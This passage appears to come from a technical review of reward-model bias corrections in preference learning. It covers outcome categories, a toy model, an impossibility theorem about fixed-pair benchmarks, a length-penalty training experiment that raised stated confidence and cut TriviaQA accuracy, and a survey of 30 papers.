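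| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, in which case weakening it will improve quality, or the feature may carry real information, in which case weakening the correction won't normally help. Testing several strengths can show which cause applies.

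An example using formulas from the same work shows how one correction can lead to different outcomes. Suppose responses vary in length, confidence and substance, and true quality is substance alone. The reward model adds all three with equal weight, and the correction removes length from the sum. In the starting language model, each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence and substance are uncorrelated.

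Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. This raises each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. If length has correlation r with confidence and s with substance, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −r/β and average substance by −s/β. The table uses β = 4.

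| r (length and confidence) | s (length and substance) | Change in confidence | Change in substance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.075 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.125 | +0.075 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.075 | Overcorrection |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.125 | −0.075 | Harmful substitution |

When longer answers tend to be less confident (r = −0.5), rewarding length also lowers confidence. Removing the length reward therefore raises confidence, even though the reward model's weight on confidence stays the same.

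The last row shows a weakness in the classification. Confidence falls there, so the correction has weakened a second bias along with the first, yet the outcome still counts as harmful substitution because the definition includes a change in another spurious feature in either direction. The loss of quality in that row comes entirely from the link between length and substance. "Substitution" is therefore broader than a shift of reliance from one bias to another, and a reader needs the sign of each change to tell whether such a shift has happened.

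### What a benchmark of fixed pairs can't show

All five rows of the example use the same reward model and the same correction. They differ only in the starting language model, which a benchmark of fixed response pairs doesn't use, so the benchmark would give all five the same score. The impossibility theorem in *Reward Bias Substitution* generalizes this. The proof constructs four cases with identical benchmark results whose true outcomes are success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. No score calculated from the fixed pairs can distinguish these cases, whether it measures accuracy, win rate or accuracy at equal style, even if the true quality of every response is known. The theorem applies to RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

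Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as halving β, so the language model moves further from its starting point. Removing a bias usually also changes this scale.

According to a second theorem, it would be enough to measure true quality and the other spurious features in the responses of both trained language models. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the same measurements define the outcomes. The measurements are hard to obtain in practice, because someone has to measure true quality, decide which features are spurious and list them all. A clean result covers only the features on the list. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using two starting models from different families. Selecting the best of several responses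 can stand in for full training.

The impossibility theorem shows that benchmarks can fail to distinguish the outcomes, but not how often they do. Its four cases are artificial, with normally distributed features and starting models chosen to produce different results. Benchmark scores can still be useful in practice. RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly with how well reward models picked the best of 16 answers, though that comparison didn't cover biases in the chosen answers.

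### A length penalty that raised confidence

To see whether substitution happens in real training, the researchers behind *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and the scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted a length penalty from each score:

r′ = r − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each and 600 training steps. The table compares results without the penalty (λ = 0) and with the strongest penalty (λ = 8).

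| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by confidence (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, didn't change. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have concluded the penalty worked.

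Training without the penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes, not reinforcement learning itself. The proposed explanation is that hedging takes words, so a model under pressure to be brief drops its qualifications, and reward models tend to score the result as confident.

By the definitions above, this is harmful substitution. But the experiment doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, and TriviaQA answers are free-form, so pressure to be brief could lower accuracy directly. Much of the loss may come from overcorrection rather than from the rise in confidence.

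The penalties were also strong, at 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens. The usual post-hoc penalty is 0.001 points per character, or about 0.4 points per 100 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Reward models use different scales, so the comparison is rough, but a weaker penalty might have done less harm. The result comes from one language model with three billion parameters and one reward model, and larger models may respond differently.

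Sycophancy showed no significant change, although a penalty on length might be expected to encourage it. The same researchers had examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for model and prompt. A correlation between two features makes substitution possible but not certain.

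### Two published corrections, tested again

*Reward Bias Substitution* also retests two of the post-hoc length corrections described earlier, Huang and colleagues' regression and the projection from *One Bias After Another*. It uses five reward models, with and without each correction, to select the best of several candidate answers.

On AlpacaEval, as in the results above, the regression left four of the five models favouring shorter answers to the same prompt. On grade-school maths problems, it left all five favouring longer answers, and the four newer models did so more strongly than before.

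The selected answers' length-controlled win rate fell below the uncorrected model's in two cases and rose above it in two others, and accuracy on the maths problems dropped by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the losses were too large to attribute to sampling error. The projection did better, improving the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

These failures may be overcorrection or substitution. The re-test can't distinguish between the two because it didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other untargeted feature. It does show that a correction can pass its own check and still make the selected answers worse.

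The estimated effect of length depends on the data used to estimate it. In a simulation where reward followed a curve, changing only the average length in that data moved the estimated effect from +1.0 to −1.4, which reversed the direction of the correction. True quality fell with the first estimate and rose with the second.

### Thirty papers and their missing measurements

*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify a success. In five, including the two whose corrections it re-tested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve measured the resulting language model or the selected answers and reported an improvement, but didn't report changes in a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on true quality at that stage.

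None of the 30 papers measured how confident the resulting responses were, the feature that changed in the length-penalty experiment. This omission is more informative than the headline count, because a paper fails certification if it doesn't track untargeted features, even when its method has no side effects. The survey therefore shows how little researchers have checked for substitution, but it can't show how often substitution occurs.

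Some studies have partly measured what else changes when a bias is corrected. Shinoda and colleagues counted exclamation marks after correcting for length and found that they increased in one combination of models. Liu and colleagues measured quality and sycophancy after training with BiasReducer and found favourable or neutral results for both. But BiasReducer corrects several biases together, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of correcting length alone.
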